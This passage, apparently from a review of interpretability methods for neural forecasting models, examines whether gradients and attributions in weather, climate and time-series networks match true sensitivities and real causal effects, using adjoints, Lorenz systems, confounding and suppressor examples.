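A central difference can't replace the sign test. At 16 degrees, a 5-degree step gives (50.18 − 50.98) / 10 = −0.08, which equals the gradient, even though warming by 5 degrees raises the forecast. The result is negative because cooling by 5 degrees raises the forecast more. The match confirms that the derivative is correct, but not that its sign predicts the effect of a 5-degree change.

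In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) carried out an unusually large check of this kind. They rewrote a leading land-surface model so that software could differentiate it, then computed gradients showing how near-surface soil temperature after 50 hours depends on initial soil temperatures. They compared these gradients with 84,254 stable, nonzero central differences. The error was at most 1 per cent in 95.79 per cent of cases, and the signs matched in 98.22 per cent.

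A wrong sign means an error of at least 100 per cent, so all the mismatched signs are among the 4.21 per cent of cases with errors above 1 per cent. About 42 per cent of the signs in that group were wrong, which makes those derivatives little better than chance at showing direction. The rest were nearly exact. The comparison covers only cases where the finite difference settled, so the success rate may not hold where it didn't.

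Physical limits can restrict the steps too. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026), which presents a differentiable regional weather model, describes a check on a 30-minute forecast. Each change to the wind or temperature needed two extra runs, one in each direction. Changes to water vapour only added moisture, since subtracting it could have produced negative amounts, so each needed one extra run to compare with the original forecast.

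In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) adapted the check to a neural network that generates states of the atmosphere from sea surface temperatures, the date and the time of day. The network starts from random noise, so they kept the noise fixed and changed only the other inputs. They moved from one historical date to another, rather than inventing small steps, and compared the change in the network's output with the change its gradients implied. For sunlight reflected from a small area of the North Atlantic, the typical difference between the two was 0.76 watts per square metre.

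Using real dates keeps the inputs realistic, but the comparison covers the combined effect of the ocean, the date and the time. The total could be accurate because the network's response to the date is accurate, even if some of the signs for sea temperature are wrong. Dobra and colleagues also point out that an explanation can agree with the network's output without being physically meaningful. When they computed how the Earth's overall radiation balance responds to sea temperature, the network's sensitivities in the Pacific were 10 to 100 times larger than those from physics-based climate models.

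## How well do gradients match a known true sensitivity?

Sign tests and finite differences compare a gradient with the model's own behaviour, so they can't show whether the model responds to its inputs as the system it forecasts does. To check that, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer. Some plant important features in artificial data and check whether explanations identify them. Others train a network to imitate a system with known equations and compare the network's gradients with the system's true derivatives.

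An explanation can be faithful even if it doesn't match the true sensitivity, because it may correctly describe a wrong response that the network learned.

### Data with planted features

For time series, the best-known test of this kind is by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 artificial datasets by combining ten layouts with seven ways of generating background noise. Each example has 50 variables over 50 time steps, or 2,500 inputs. In the basic design, they added 1 to every input in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, then trained a network to tell the classes apart. Since only the block differs between the classes, a good explanation should highlight the block and nothing else.

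The study compared ten explanation methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks. Precision measured how much of what a method highlighted was in the block, and recall measured how much of the block the method highlighted.

Most combinations of network and method did badly, even though the networks classified more than 95 per cent of examples correctly. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable at those steps. The type of network affected the scores more than the explanation method did. Ismail and colleagues masked the inputs that each method ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell. The methods with the fastest fall usually had the lowest precision and recall, which is another reason not to rely on deletion tests alone.

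They improved the results considerably with a two-step correction. It measures how much the explanation changes when a whole time step is masked, then how much it changes when a single variable at that step is masked, and multiplies the two.

The weakness of such benchmarks is that a network doesn't have to use every input the researchers planted. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that adds up three planted inputs is right 96 per cent of the time. A network could therefore ignore 97 inputs in a block of 100 and still pass the 95 per cent threshold. A faithful explanation would then highlight only the other three and get a recall of 3 per cent. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need every planted input. They masked inputs progressively to find the ones it did need, but they still score the explanation against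 the whole block.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) used the same ten layouts and raised the scores of several explanation methods by training the networks differently. A low score can therefore come from the network rather than the explanation method.

The benchmark's precision and recall scores also measure only how well a method locates the important inputs, not whether it gets the direction of their effect right. With independent normal noise, the ideal classifier's log odds rise by 2 for each unit increase in a planted input and don't depend on the other inputs, so a researcher could check direction by counting how many planted inputs have a positive gradient.

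Forecasts are numbers rather than classes, so a regression benchmark is more relevant than a classification one. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so each input's true contribution is known. However, the benchmark excludes interactions between inputs, and a trained network may have learned somewhat different functions from the ones that generated the data.

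### What an adjoint computes

Equations give a more detailed reference than planted features because they determine the sign and size of the derivative for every input. Meteorologists compute these derivatives with an adjoint, a program that works backwards from one output of a simulator to all its starting values. *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) defines the adjoint as the transpose of the simulator linearised around a particular forecast.

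In the lake model, the state is a pair of numbers, today's level and yesterday's. The matrix for one day's step has the rows (1.5, −0.6) and (1, 0). The first row gives tomorrow's level, and the second turns today's level into the new "yesterday". A tangent-linear model multiplies a small change in the starting state by this matrix once per day, so it follows one change forwards in time.

The adjoint swaps the matrix's rows and columns and works backward from the forecast. For the level two days ahead, it starts with (1, 0), which selects that level. One step back gives (1.5, −0.6), and another gives (1.65, −0.9). An extra centimetre today therefore raises the forecast by 1.65 cm, and one yesterday lowers it by 0.9 cm.

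This is the same calculation as backpropagation, which neural-network software does automatically. For a traditional weather simulator, programmers have usually had to write the adjoint by hand, which Vonich and Hakim describe as tedious and expensive. The programmers also have to decide how to treat processes that switch on and off, such as rain.

An adjoint gives the derivatives of the simulator. If the simulator also produced the network's training data, these are the true derivatives of the system the network is supposed to imitate. If the network learned from real weather instead, the simulator is only another approximation of the atmosphere. Its adjoint is still a useful reference, but a mismatch could come from errors in the simulator.

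### A chaotic system with three variables

Higgs and colleagues chose the Lorenz-63 system for their comparison because its equations are short and fully known:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles around one of two lobes and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict x, y and z 0.25 time units (25 simulation steps) ahead. The network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data.

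They calculated the true sensitivities without the network, using the derivatives of the equations to follow small changes through the same 25 steps. For example, a small increase in x changes the rate at which y grows by 28 − z times that increase. This gives nine derivatives at each starting point, one for each pair of input and output.

Higgs and colleagues compared seven explanation methods: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the units according to how much each contributed. Attributions aren't derivatives, so judging them only against the true derivatives would be unfair. The researchers therefore made two more references by putting the true derivatives into the formulas for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

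Each method agreed best with the reference built for its own family. The plain gradient, for example, agreed best with the plain derivatives, so it is the right choice for estimating the effect of a small change.

The sign comparison left out the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs could be numerical noise. In the remaining cases, attribution methods had the same sign as their own family's reference 90 to 100 per cent of the time, and as the other attribution family's reference 65 to 76 per cent of the time. Sizes differed much more than signs. Apart from one version of LRP, sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with a method's own reference but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other attribution family's.

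Both attribution families multiply a derivative by the input's distance from a reference value, and for x and y that reference value is close to zero in both families. This is a likelier reason for the partial agreement on signs than the one Higgs and colleagues give, which is that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each derivative. Some of those signs change as the state moves. For example, the factor 28 − z becomes negative when z rises above 28.

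The network was highly accurate, but its gradients weren't right everywhere. They were closest to the true derivatives in the corridor between the lobes, where a small change can send the state to a different lobe, even though the forecasts were least accurate there. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors hardly grow on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well.

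Part of this pattern may come from measuring agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of derivatives are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Large derivatives dominate this score. If the true derivatives are (10, 0.5, −0.5) and the network's are (10, −0.5, 0.5), the cosine similarity is 0.99, although two of the three signs are wrong. In the corridor, the system stretches small changes much more in one direction than in the others, so a network could score well there by getting the largest derivatives right.

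### Four accurate models of a heated fluid

Chen and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by testing four networks on Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below and cooled from above. Warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks, forming rotating cells. They simulated this in two dimensions on a 128 by 64 grid, using 50 runs for training and 20 for testing. The reference derivatives came from the adjoint of the simulator that generated the data, so a mismatch between them and the networks' gradients can't come from a difference in the underlying equations.

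The four networks were surrogates that predict what the simulator would compute. FNO and AFNO process the fluid's state as a combination of waves, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention. All four had the same training data, loss function and optimiser. In 100-step rollouts, the average error stayed below about 12 per cent of the size of the true state for every network, and below 6 per cent for IFactFormer-RB.

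Chen and colleagues then explained one number, the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. They computed its gradient with respect to the temperature and velocity at every grid point, at the start and at each step in between.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average error of the gradient | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
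| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The error is the size of the difference between the network's gradient and the adjoint's, divided by the size of the adjoint's. Three of the four networks had errors above 1, which is the error a gradient of zero everywhere would have. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its gradients were no more accurate than those of the worst forecaster.

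Chen and colleagues didn't count the wrong signs, but the cosine similarities allow a rough estimate. If the true and learned derivatives followed bell curves centred on zero, a similarity of 0.8 would mean about 80 per cent of the signs matched, 0.5 would mean 67 per cent, and 0.3 would mean 60 per cent. Guessing would match 50 per cent. Real sensitivity maps don't follow bell curves, so the actual shares could be quite different.

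In one test run, the true sensitivity to the early temperature was a continuous band, almost all of one sign, along the edge of a plume that later moved into the target region. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this band well. Swin Transformer's map instead had patches of both signs, with exaggerated values near the target and little sensitivity along much of the band. Someone relying on those signs would get the direction of the effect wrong for parts of the fluid that did affect the target.

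These signs were still faithful to the network. Chen and colleagues made a set of finite changes to the starting state and ran both the simulator and the surrogates. Each surrogate's gradients closely predicted how that surrogate would respond. But most of the surrogates had learned the wrong response to a change, and Swin Transformer's differed most from the simulator's. The adjoint predicted the simulator's response well except for the largest changes, so these errors came mainly from wrong derivatives rather than curvature.

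### Why accurate models can have wrong derivatives

Training a network to predict the next state constrains its slopes only indirectly, so a small forecast error doesn't guarantee a correct slope. For example, the function 0.7x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from 0.7x by more than 0.01, but its slope often has the wrong sign.

The training data may also leave many derivatives undetermined. Each state of the simulated fluid contains 24,576 numbers: a temperature and two velocity components at each of 8,192 grid points. The 50 training runs provide at most about 17,500 states. If a linear model were fitted to these states with no other assumptions, the data would leave its slope undetermined in about 7,000 independent directions. A network's design and training have to determine what the data don't, which is one reason why two networks trained on the same data can have such different gradients.

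Chen and colleagues suspect that networks that keep only some of the waves may lose the narrow paths along which a local change travels, and that attention within small windows may fragment the sensitivity. They present these as hypotheses because the networks differ in more than design, for example in their number of parameters.

Wrong derivatives matter even to users who never ask for an explanation. Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to estimate how uncertain a forecast is. If a network responds incorrectly to small changes, the spread of those forecasts will be wrong, even if the main forecast is accurate. Chen and colleagues propose testing whether training on the adjoint's derivatives as well as the simulator's states would help. Such training is possible only where a suitable adjoint exists.

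### El Niño without an adjoint

No matching adjoint exists for the El Niño network, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence: the network's response to realistic changes, consistency across events and the fit with known mechanisms.

All four convection surrogates had gradients that matched their own responses, including the two whose cosine similarity with the true sensitivity was only 0.3. The same match in the El Niño network shows that the gradients are faithful to the network, so it is not evidence that the real ocean behaves the same way.

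Consistency across events is somewhat more informative. The patterns persisted when Chen and colleagues left out each of the strongest events in turn, so they don't come from one unusual year. But a network that had learned a wrong response could repeat it in every event. The maps show only grid points where the average gradient differed from zero at the 5 per cent significance level. A map of this resolution has about 21,600 points, including land, so around 1,000 could pass by chance even if the true average were zero everywhere. Small isolated patches are therefore weak evidence of a real response.

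The fit with known mechanisms is the best evidence, partly because it involves timing as well as sign. Clear patterns appeared about nine months before the event's peak. Positive sensitivity to sea temperature began in the eastern Pacific and spread west over the following months, while sensitivity to westerly winds strengthened. This matches an established feedback in which a warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, which warms the ocean further. Still, researchers have proposed mechanisms linking El Niño to many parts of the oceans, so a different pattern of signs might also have matched one of them. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with established dynamics rather than as direct validation.

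They also repeated the analysis for La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, and found broadly reversed signs. This is as expected if they differentiated the strength of La Niña, which increases as the temperature index falls. If they differentiated the index itself, the reversal would be a warning, because a warmer eastern Pacific should raise the index in both kinds of event. In a linear model, the gradient would be the same for both.

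### Cyclone Xynthia

Weather models trained on real observations have no exact reference for their gradients, but researchers can compare the gradients with sensitivities from the adjoint of a physics-based model. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, did this for Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in 2010. They used SFNO, a neural weather model that forecasts in six-hour steps, and computed how the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the weather 36 hours earlier. An earlier study had computed the corresponding sensitivities with the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy weather model.

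The two sets of maps looked very similar. Both had a narrow strip of positive sensitivity to moisture, running from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The strip lay within an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, so more moisture there strengthened the forecast winds. The maps also agreed on an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to north–south wind, although SFNO's patterns were coarser and had lower peaks.

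Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different data and used different grids and somewhat different variables. SFNO, for example, uses relative humidity where COAMPS uses the actual amount of water vapour. They therefore report no correlation or count of matching signs.

It also found a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere that the researchers couldn't explain physically and that may be spurious. SFNO depended heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure. Geopotential is closely related to temperature and pressure, so the network may use it in place of other variables. If so, the gradients for those other variables would understate how much they matter in the atmosphere.

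The researchers then changed the starting weather in the direction of the gradient, by at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 degree for temperature. This increased the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places. Reversing the changes decreased it by about the same amount, so the model responded almost linearly. But like other tests that change many inputs together, this one could easily miss a few wrong gradient signs.

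Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, also found good agreement in a much larger comparison. They report a correlation of at least 0.7 between sensitivities from neural models and those from adjoints in more than 100 cases. If the same bell-curve estimate applied, about 75 per cent of signs would match at a correlation of 0.7. However, the reported correlation comes from a slide that doesn't describe how it was calculated.

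### Unphysical derivatives in GraphCast

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist reached a less favourable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (2024). They compared GraphCast with MPAS-A, a physics-based model that has an adjoint, using the weather of 1 January 2022. They first confirmed that the software's derivatives matched GraphCast's response to tiny changes, so a programming error can't explain what they found.

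They started with a small change to the west-to-east wind at one point in a jet stream and followed its effect for six hours. The effect spread downstream in both models, but with opposite signs at the height of the jet. GraphCast also had a strong response at the original point, where MPAS-A had none.

Working backwards from the temperature at one point gave a similar result. A jet stream carries air hundreds of kilometres in six hours, so the temperature should depend on conditions upstream. It did in MPAS-A, but in GraphCast it depended on the earlier temperature only at the same point. GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity was also about ten times stronger than MPAS-A's.

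A model could forecast well even with derivatives like these. Suppose the wind moves the air one grid point per step, so the next temperature at a point equals the current temperature just upstream. If the temperatures are 10.0 upstream, 10.4 at the point and 10.7 downstream, the correct forecast is 10.0. A model that doubles the temperature at the point and subtracts the one downstream forecasts 20.8 − 10.7 = 10.1, and it will be similarly accurate whenever temperatures change smoothly from point to point. But its derivatives are 0 upstream, +2 at the point and −1 downstream, when they should be 1, 0 and 0. Changing the temperature at only one grid point exposes the error, because it creates a spike that real weather maps rarely contain.

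Tian and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, which solves the main equations of atmospheric motion and uses neural networks for smaller-scale processes such as cloud formation. Its gradients did show the expected upstream pattern, probably because of the built-in equations, but they were noisy at several heights.

These problems matter for data assimilation, which corrects a model's starting state with new observations. Some weather centres use an adjoint to work out which parts of the starting state to change. Tian and colleagues warn that with GraphCast's derivatives, one observation could lead to noisy corrections in the wrong places. The forecast might fit that observation better but become worse elsewhere.

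### Why the weather studies disagree

The favourable and unfavourable results come from quite different tests. SFNO and GraphCast are also different networks, but that can't fully explain the difference in results, because Doyle and Lloveras illustrate the agreement they report with a GraphCast example, a storm that flooded California in 2019.

The choice of output probably matters too. The Xynthia study explained the average energy over a region after 36 hours, while Tian and colleagues looked at a single point after six hours. Errors at individual points can partly cancel in a regional average. A reader comparing two maps by eye is also likely to notice the shared large-scale pattern and miss small patches with the wrong sign.

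The reference adjoints also differ: the COAMPS adjoint included moist processes, such as the formation of cloud and rain, while the MPAS-A adjoint covered only the air's large-scale motion. It left out smaller-scale processes such as convection because they are hard to linearise. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, so an adjoint that omits this heating will underestimate the effect of humidity. Part of the tenfold difference in humidity sensitivity may therefore be an error in the reference. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to reduce this problem, and the omission less easily explains GraphCast's strong response at the original point.

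Researchers can compare a neural model with a physics-based one without an adjoint by making the same change in both. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) used FuXi, a neural weather model, to search for the changes in starting weather that grow fastest. It then applied them in WRF, a widely used physics-based model. The changes grew in similar ways in both models across twelve tropical cyclones.

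Growth measures how large an effect becomes, so this agreement doesn't confirm the sign at any particular place. But the method could test signs if researchers recorded the direction of the change in one chosen output, such as a cyclone's wind speed. Beyond the two original forecasts, they would need only one more forecast from each model per change. If the neural model's response matched its gradient but the physics-based model's output moved the other way, the explanation would be faithful to the neural model, and the two models would disagree about the atmosphere.

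## Does a feature that raises the forecast also raise the real outcome?

Some of the convection networks had wrong derivatives because they had learned the simulator's behaviour imperfectly. But even a forecaster that makes the best possible use of its inputs can have a gradient whose sign is wrong for changing the real outcome. A forecaster only has to learn which values tend to occur together, and they can do so without one affecting the other.

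### A hidden common cause

Suppose hot weather increases both today's ice cream sales and tomorrow's drownings. Let z be the temperature, measured from its average. Sales are x = z + noise, where the noise has the same variance as z, and drownings equal z. The forecaster receives the sales but not the temperature.

The best linear coefficient is the covariance of sales and drownings divided by the variance of sales. If z and the noise each have a variance of 1, the covariance is 1 and the variance of sales is 2, so the forecast is 0.5x. This matches the records, where drownings average 1 above their mean when sales are 2 above theirs. But if a shop gives away free ice cream, x and the forecast rise while z and the number of drownings stay the same. More data wouldn't fix this, because the estimated coefficient would only get closer to 0.5.

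A hidden common cause can also give the gradient the opposite sign from the real effect. Suppose a hotel charges more when it expects high demand, so its price is x = z + noise, where z is now demand. Bookings are z − 0.2x, because a higher price puts some guests off. A model that receives only the price learns a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. Raising the price by 1 raises the forecast by 0.3 but lowers actual bookings by 0.2. If the analyst adds demand as an input, the model can learn z − 0.2x, and the gradient for the price becomes −0.2.

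Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model to health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. In this model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lower the predicted risk. These signs are faithful to the model, but they are not a reason for a doctor to raise a patient's blood pressure. One possible reason for the signs is that serious illness can reduce both weight and blood pressure.

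The promotion flag in the grocery model has a similar problem because shops choose when to run promotions. Kechyn compared the average size of the attributions on promotion days and other days for 40 series. The median ratio was 1.02, but the ratio was above 2 for about a fifth of the series. The model may rely on the flag in those series because promotions increase sales, or because managers schedule them for days when sales would have been high anyway.

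Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that, under four conditions, changing an input has a nonzero average effect on a model's prediction exactly when that input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, the dependencies in the data must match the causal structure, no relevant variable may be missing, and no input may be an effect of the outcome. Forecasts usually meet the last condition because their inputs come before the outcome, but the condition about missing variables is much harder to meet.

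Cheng and colleagues also prove a weaker result that allows some hidden causes, as long as the inputs include a stand-in for each. Ice cream sales would count as a stand-in for heat, so a nonzero effect for them would be correct under the theorem. That standard is reasonable for checking whether a model tracks a real mechanism, but not for predicting what would happen if a council banned ice cream.

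### Suppressor variables

An input can have a large gradient even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a sensor at the bottom of a reservoir reads x₁ = s + d, where s is the pressure of the water and d is the pressure of the air above it, and a barometer reads x₂ = d. If the water level hardly changes overnight and doesn't depend on air pressure, the best forecast of tomorrow's water pressure is x₁ − x₂, which equals s.

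The gradient for the barometer reading is −1, although air pressure is unrelated to the outcome. The barometer reading is a suppressor variable, an input that improves a forecast by removing irrelevant variation from another input. If air pressure rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the forecast stays the same. The forecast falls by 1 only if the barometer reading rises by 1 on its own, for example because the instrument is faulty.

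The simplest example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same equations. The paper also gives a nonlinear example, in which the best model is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The derivative with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂. Since s₁ and s₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, this derivative is positive for half the inputs and negative for the other half.

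Readers can easily mistake a suppressor's sign for a discovery about the real outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In this example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.

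A reading of 125 after no carbohydrates is typical of a patient with diabetes, and the probability of diabetes is 99.8 per cent. After 100 grams, the same reading is typical of a healthy patient, and the probability is below 0.01 per cent. Each extra gram lowers the log odds of diabetes by 0.16. The prediction should fall, because breakfast explains the high reading, but a reader could take the minus sign to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

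### Does the model "use" a suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that explanations shouldn't credit suppressors. Their proposed minimum requirement, the statistical association property, is that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all violate it.

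Their argument is based on how people use explanations. An engineer who knows that air pressure doesn't affect the water level might reject the reservoir model, even though its forecasts are perfect. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex might conclude that it discriminates, even though the model could be using it to remove the influence of sex from another input. And someone who wants to change the outcome might try to change a suppressor, which would have no effect on it.

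The size of the gradient doesn't help identify suppressors. Haufe and colleagues consider an informative input and a suppressor with correlated noise. The best weight on the suppressor is −c(s₁/s₂) times the weight on the informative input, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative input and the suppressor. With c = 0.5 and s₁ ten times s₂, the suppressor's weight is five times the size of the informative input's, with the opposite sign. If c were −0.5, the two weights would have the same sign. The sign of the suppressor's weight therefore depends on how the noise in the two inputs is related, not on the outcome.

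Deletion tests also can't show whether a feature affects the real outcome. Replacing the barometer reading with its average makes the reservoir forecast wrong by however much the air pressure differs from its average, so the test would confirm that the barometer matters to the forecast.

A good reply is that the barometer does matter to the model. Janzing and colleagues look only at the numbers entered into the program, and by that standard the gradient of −1 is correct. A technician needs to know it, because a barometer that reads 1 too high makes the forecast 1 too low. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that "correcting" a model that relies on a suppressor could make its predictions worse. Without the barometer, the reservoir model couldn't separate water pressure from air pressure.

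Haufe and colleagues respond that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The reservoir forecast depends on the barometer entry but is statistically independent of the air pressure, because the subtraction removes the pressure's effect. The sign is therefore faithful to the model but misleading about the world.

Studying the model further cannot show whether its gradient matches a real effect; that requires knowing where the inputs come from. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were instead the water flowing into and out of the reservoir, and the model forecast the change in the reservoir's volume as x₁ − x₂. The function and its gradient would be the same as before, but the −1 would now match a real effect, because releasing more water lowers the volume.

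One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each input's weight in a linear model with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the reservoir example, the pressure sensor gets a positive score and the barometer gets zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear models by applying it to a linear approximation of the model near the input.

However, Pattern doesn't show which inputs raise the outcome, although it is useful for showing which ones go with a high forecast. Ice cream sales still get a plus because they rise and fall with the forecast. In the lake model, where neighbouring days are strongly correlated, yesterday's level would also get a plus, even though its true direct effect on tomorrow's level is −0.6.

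A simpler check tests whether each input is associated with the outcome on its own. Cheng and colleagues prove that this detects suppressors like the barometer, but it also rejects some inputs that matter only in combination. For example, if two independent inputs are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the outcome is their product, neither is correlated with the outcome, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore prefer to keep combinations of inputs and correct the scores with a diagram of what causes what. Their method gives the breakfast a score of zero, but the analyst must already know the diagram.

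### Granger causality

Researchers who study several time series at once often use a weaker notion of cause that they can test with forecasts. Series A Granger-causes series B if the past values of A and B together predict B better than B's past values alone. *Global cognitive graph properties dynamics of hippocampal formation* (2023) describes the usual test, which fits one model with only B's past and another with both pasts, then checks whether the model with both predicts significantly better. Adding the promotion flag to Kechyn's sales model reduced its error score from 0.6137 to 0.6102. The test is meant to detect this kind of improvement, but a single pair of training runs doesn't show that it was more than chance.

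One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve the forecast of the other. Ice cream sales will therefore Granger-cause drownings if the data don't include the temperature, and the barometer will Granger-cause the water level if the only record of that level comes from the pressure sensor. Granger causality can be read as real causation only if we assume that the data include every common cause and that the series are measured often enough to show which change came first.

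*Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) defines the sign of such an effect strictly. One series has a positive effect on another if the next value of the second rises with every past value of the first, and a negative effect if it falls with every one. Otherwise the effect has no overall sign. By this definition, the lake's effect on its own future has no overall sign, because the coefficients are +1.5 for today's value and −0.6 for yesterday's.

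Their method, GVAR, forecasts each series as a weighted sum of past values, with neural networks recomputing the weights at every time step. The training penalises large weights and sudden changes in the weights over time. To decide which links are real, Marcinkevičs and Vogt train a second model on the same data in reverse time order. Real links should change direction when time is reversed, so they choose the cut-off at which the two models agree best after allowing for this change. On simulated data with known links, GVAR found the links about as well as several other neural methods and was better at identifying their signs.

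The sign of a GVAR weight can still differ from the sign of the gradient. Suppose the weight on a past value x is 2 − x, so x contributes (2 − x)x to the forecast. At x = 1.5, the weight is +0.5, but the derivative is 2 − 2x = −1, so a small increase in x lowers the forecast. The weight equals the average slope between 0 and 1.5, like Integrated Gradients without the multiplier. The penalty on changes in the weights over time encourages nearly constant weights, which would make the two signs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that the signs agree.

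Other methods infer causal links from a forecaster's gradients. *Transforming Causality* (2025) does this with a transformer, and *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) uses the size of each derivative, which it calls a "neural Granger sensitivity". The second paper warns that this measure doesn't establish what an intervention would do or rule out hidden common causes.

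Tests of these methods often use Lorenz-96, a chaotic system of variables arranged in a ring, whose equations specify which variables affect which. In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025), three methods identified the links among 40 variables perfectly when the system was mildly chaotic, but the task became harder as the chaos increased.

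A method can score perfectly on finding links and still get their signs wrong, and some links have no fixed sign. In Lorenz-96, a variable's rate of change includes the product of its two neighbours, so raising the neighbour on one side speeds up the variable's growth when the other neighbour is positive and slows it down when the other is negative.

Forecasters can also rely on variables that aren't direct causes even when every variable is observed. *Causal Local States* (2026) selected inputs for each Lorenz-96 variable by how much they improved the forecast. Over ten runs, it always kept the three true causes, but kept about eight inputs on average because other nearby variables also contained useful information. A gradient with respect to one of the extra inputs may be faithful to the forecaster without corresponding to a direct effect in the system.

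Brain researchers are particularly interested in the sign of an effect because some neurons excite others and some inhibit them. *Inferring correlations associated to causal interactions in brain signals using autoregressive models* (2018) presents an early signed version of Granger causality that correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition in a simulated population of neurons.

The model in *Identifiable Signed Causal Learning via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (Wang and Qiao, 2026) compresses brain scans into a few hidden variables, learns how these change over time, and uses derivatives to work out how a small rise in one region's signal affects the rate of change in another. Wang and Qiao prove that any two models of this type that fit the data equally well must give the same signs for these effects. The method recovered the links in Lorenz-96, and on simulated brain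 scans it made fewer errors on average than competing methods when identifying links.

The proof requires the number of hidden variables in the model to match the true number, which nobody knows for a real brain. If there are fewer hidden variables than regions, the result describes coordinated changes across regions rather than a change in one region alone. Wang and Qiao found stable signs across training runs on real scans, but nobody knows the true signs for those scans, so the method could be consistently wrong.

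### Steering a simulated El Niño

The most direct way to test whether a gradient's sign matches a feature's real effect is to change the feature and observe the outcome. Nobody can do this with the Pacific Ocean, but Hui and colleagues did it with a simulator in October 2026.

They used the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified simulator of the tropical Pacific with a single-layer atmosphere and a warm upper ocean above a motionless deep layer. They simulated 12,000 years and trained networks on the first 10,000 to predict the Niño-3 index, the average departure from normal sea temperature in the eastern equatorial Pacific. The networks took 2,162 inputs: the sea temperature, two components of the ocean current and the depth of the thermocline (the boundary between warm and cold water) at each of 540 grid points, plus two numbers for the time of year.

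Hui and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each with 210,000 to 240,000 parameters. All three explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in the index ten months ahead.

One study compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP with a new method, the average gradient outer product (AGOP). AGOP multiplies the entries of each gradient together in pairs and averages these products over the training data. For f = x₁ − x₂, the product of the gradient's two entries is −1, which shows that the inputs act in opposite directions but not which one raises the forecast. AGOP then sets the overall direction from the current input. At (1, −1) it returns (1, −1), but at (−1, 1) it returns (−1, 1), and moving in that direction lowers the forecast. A plus sign from AGOP therefore doesn't always mean that raising the input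 raises the forecast.

They gave each explanation four scores, all with a maximum of 1:

- **Sensitivity** measures how strongly the forecast responds to a tiny step along the explanation, compared with a step of the same size along the gradient.
- **Attribution** measures how well the part of the input that lies along the explanation reproduces the forecast's difference from the forecast for an average state.
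- **Robustness** measures how similar the explanation is to those for the most similar 1 per cent of training states.
- **Coherence** measures how similar the values are at neighbouring grid points.

The table gives the convolutional network's scores for the most extreme El Niño in the test data, ten months ahead.

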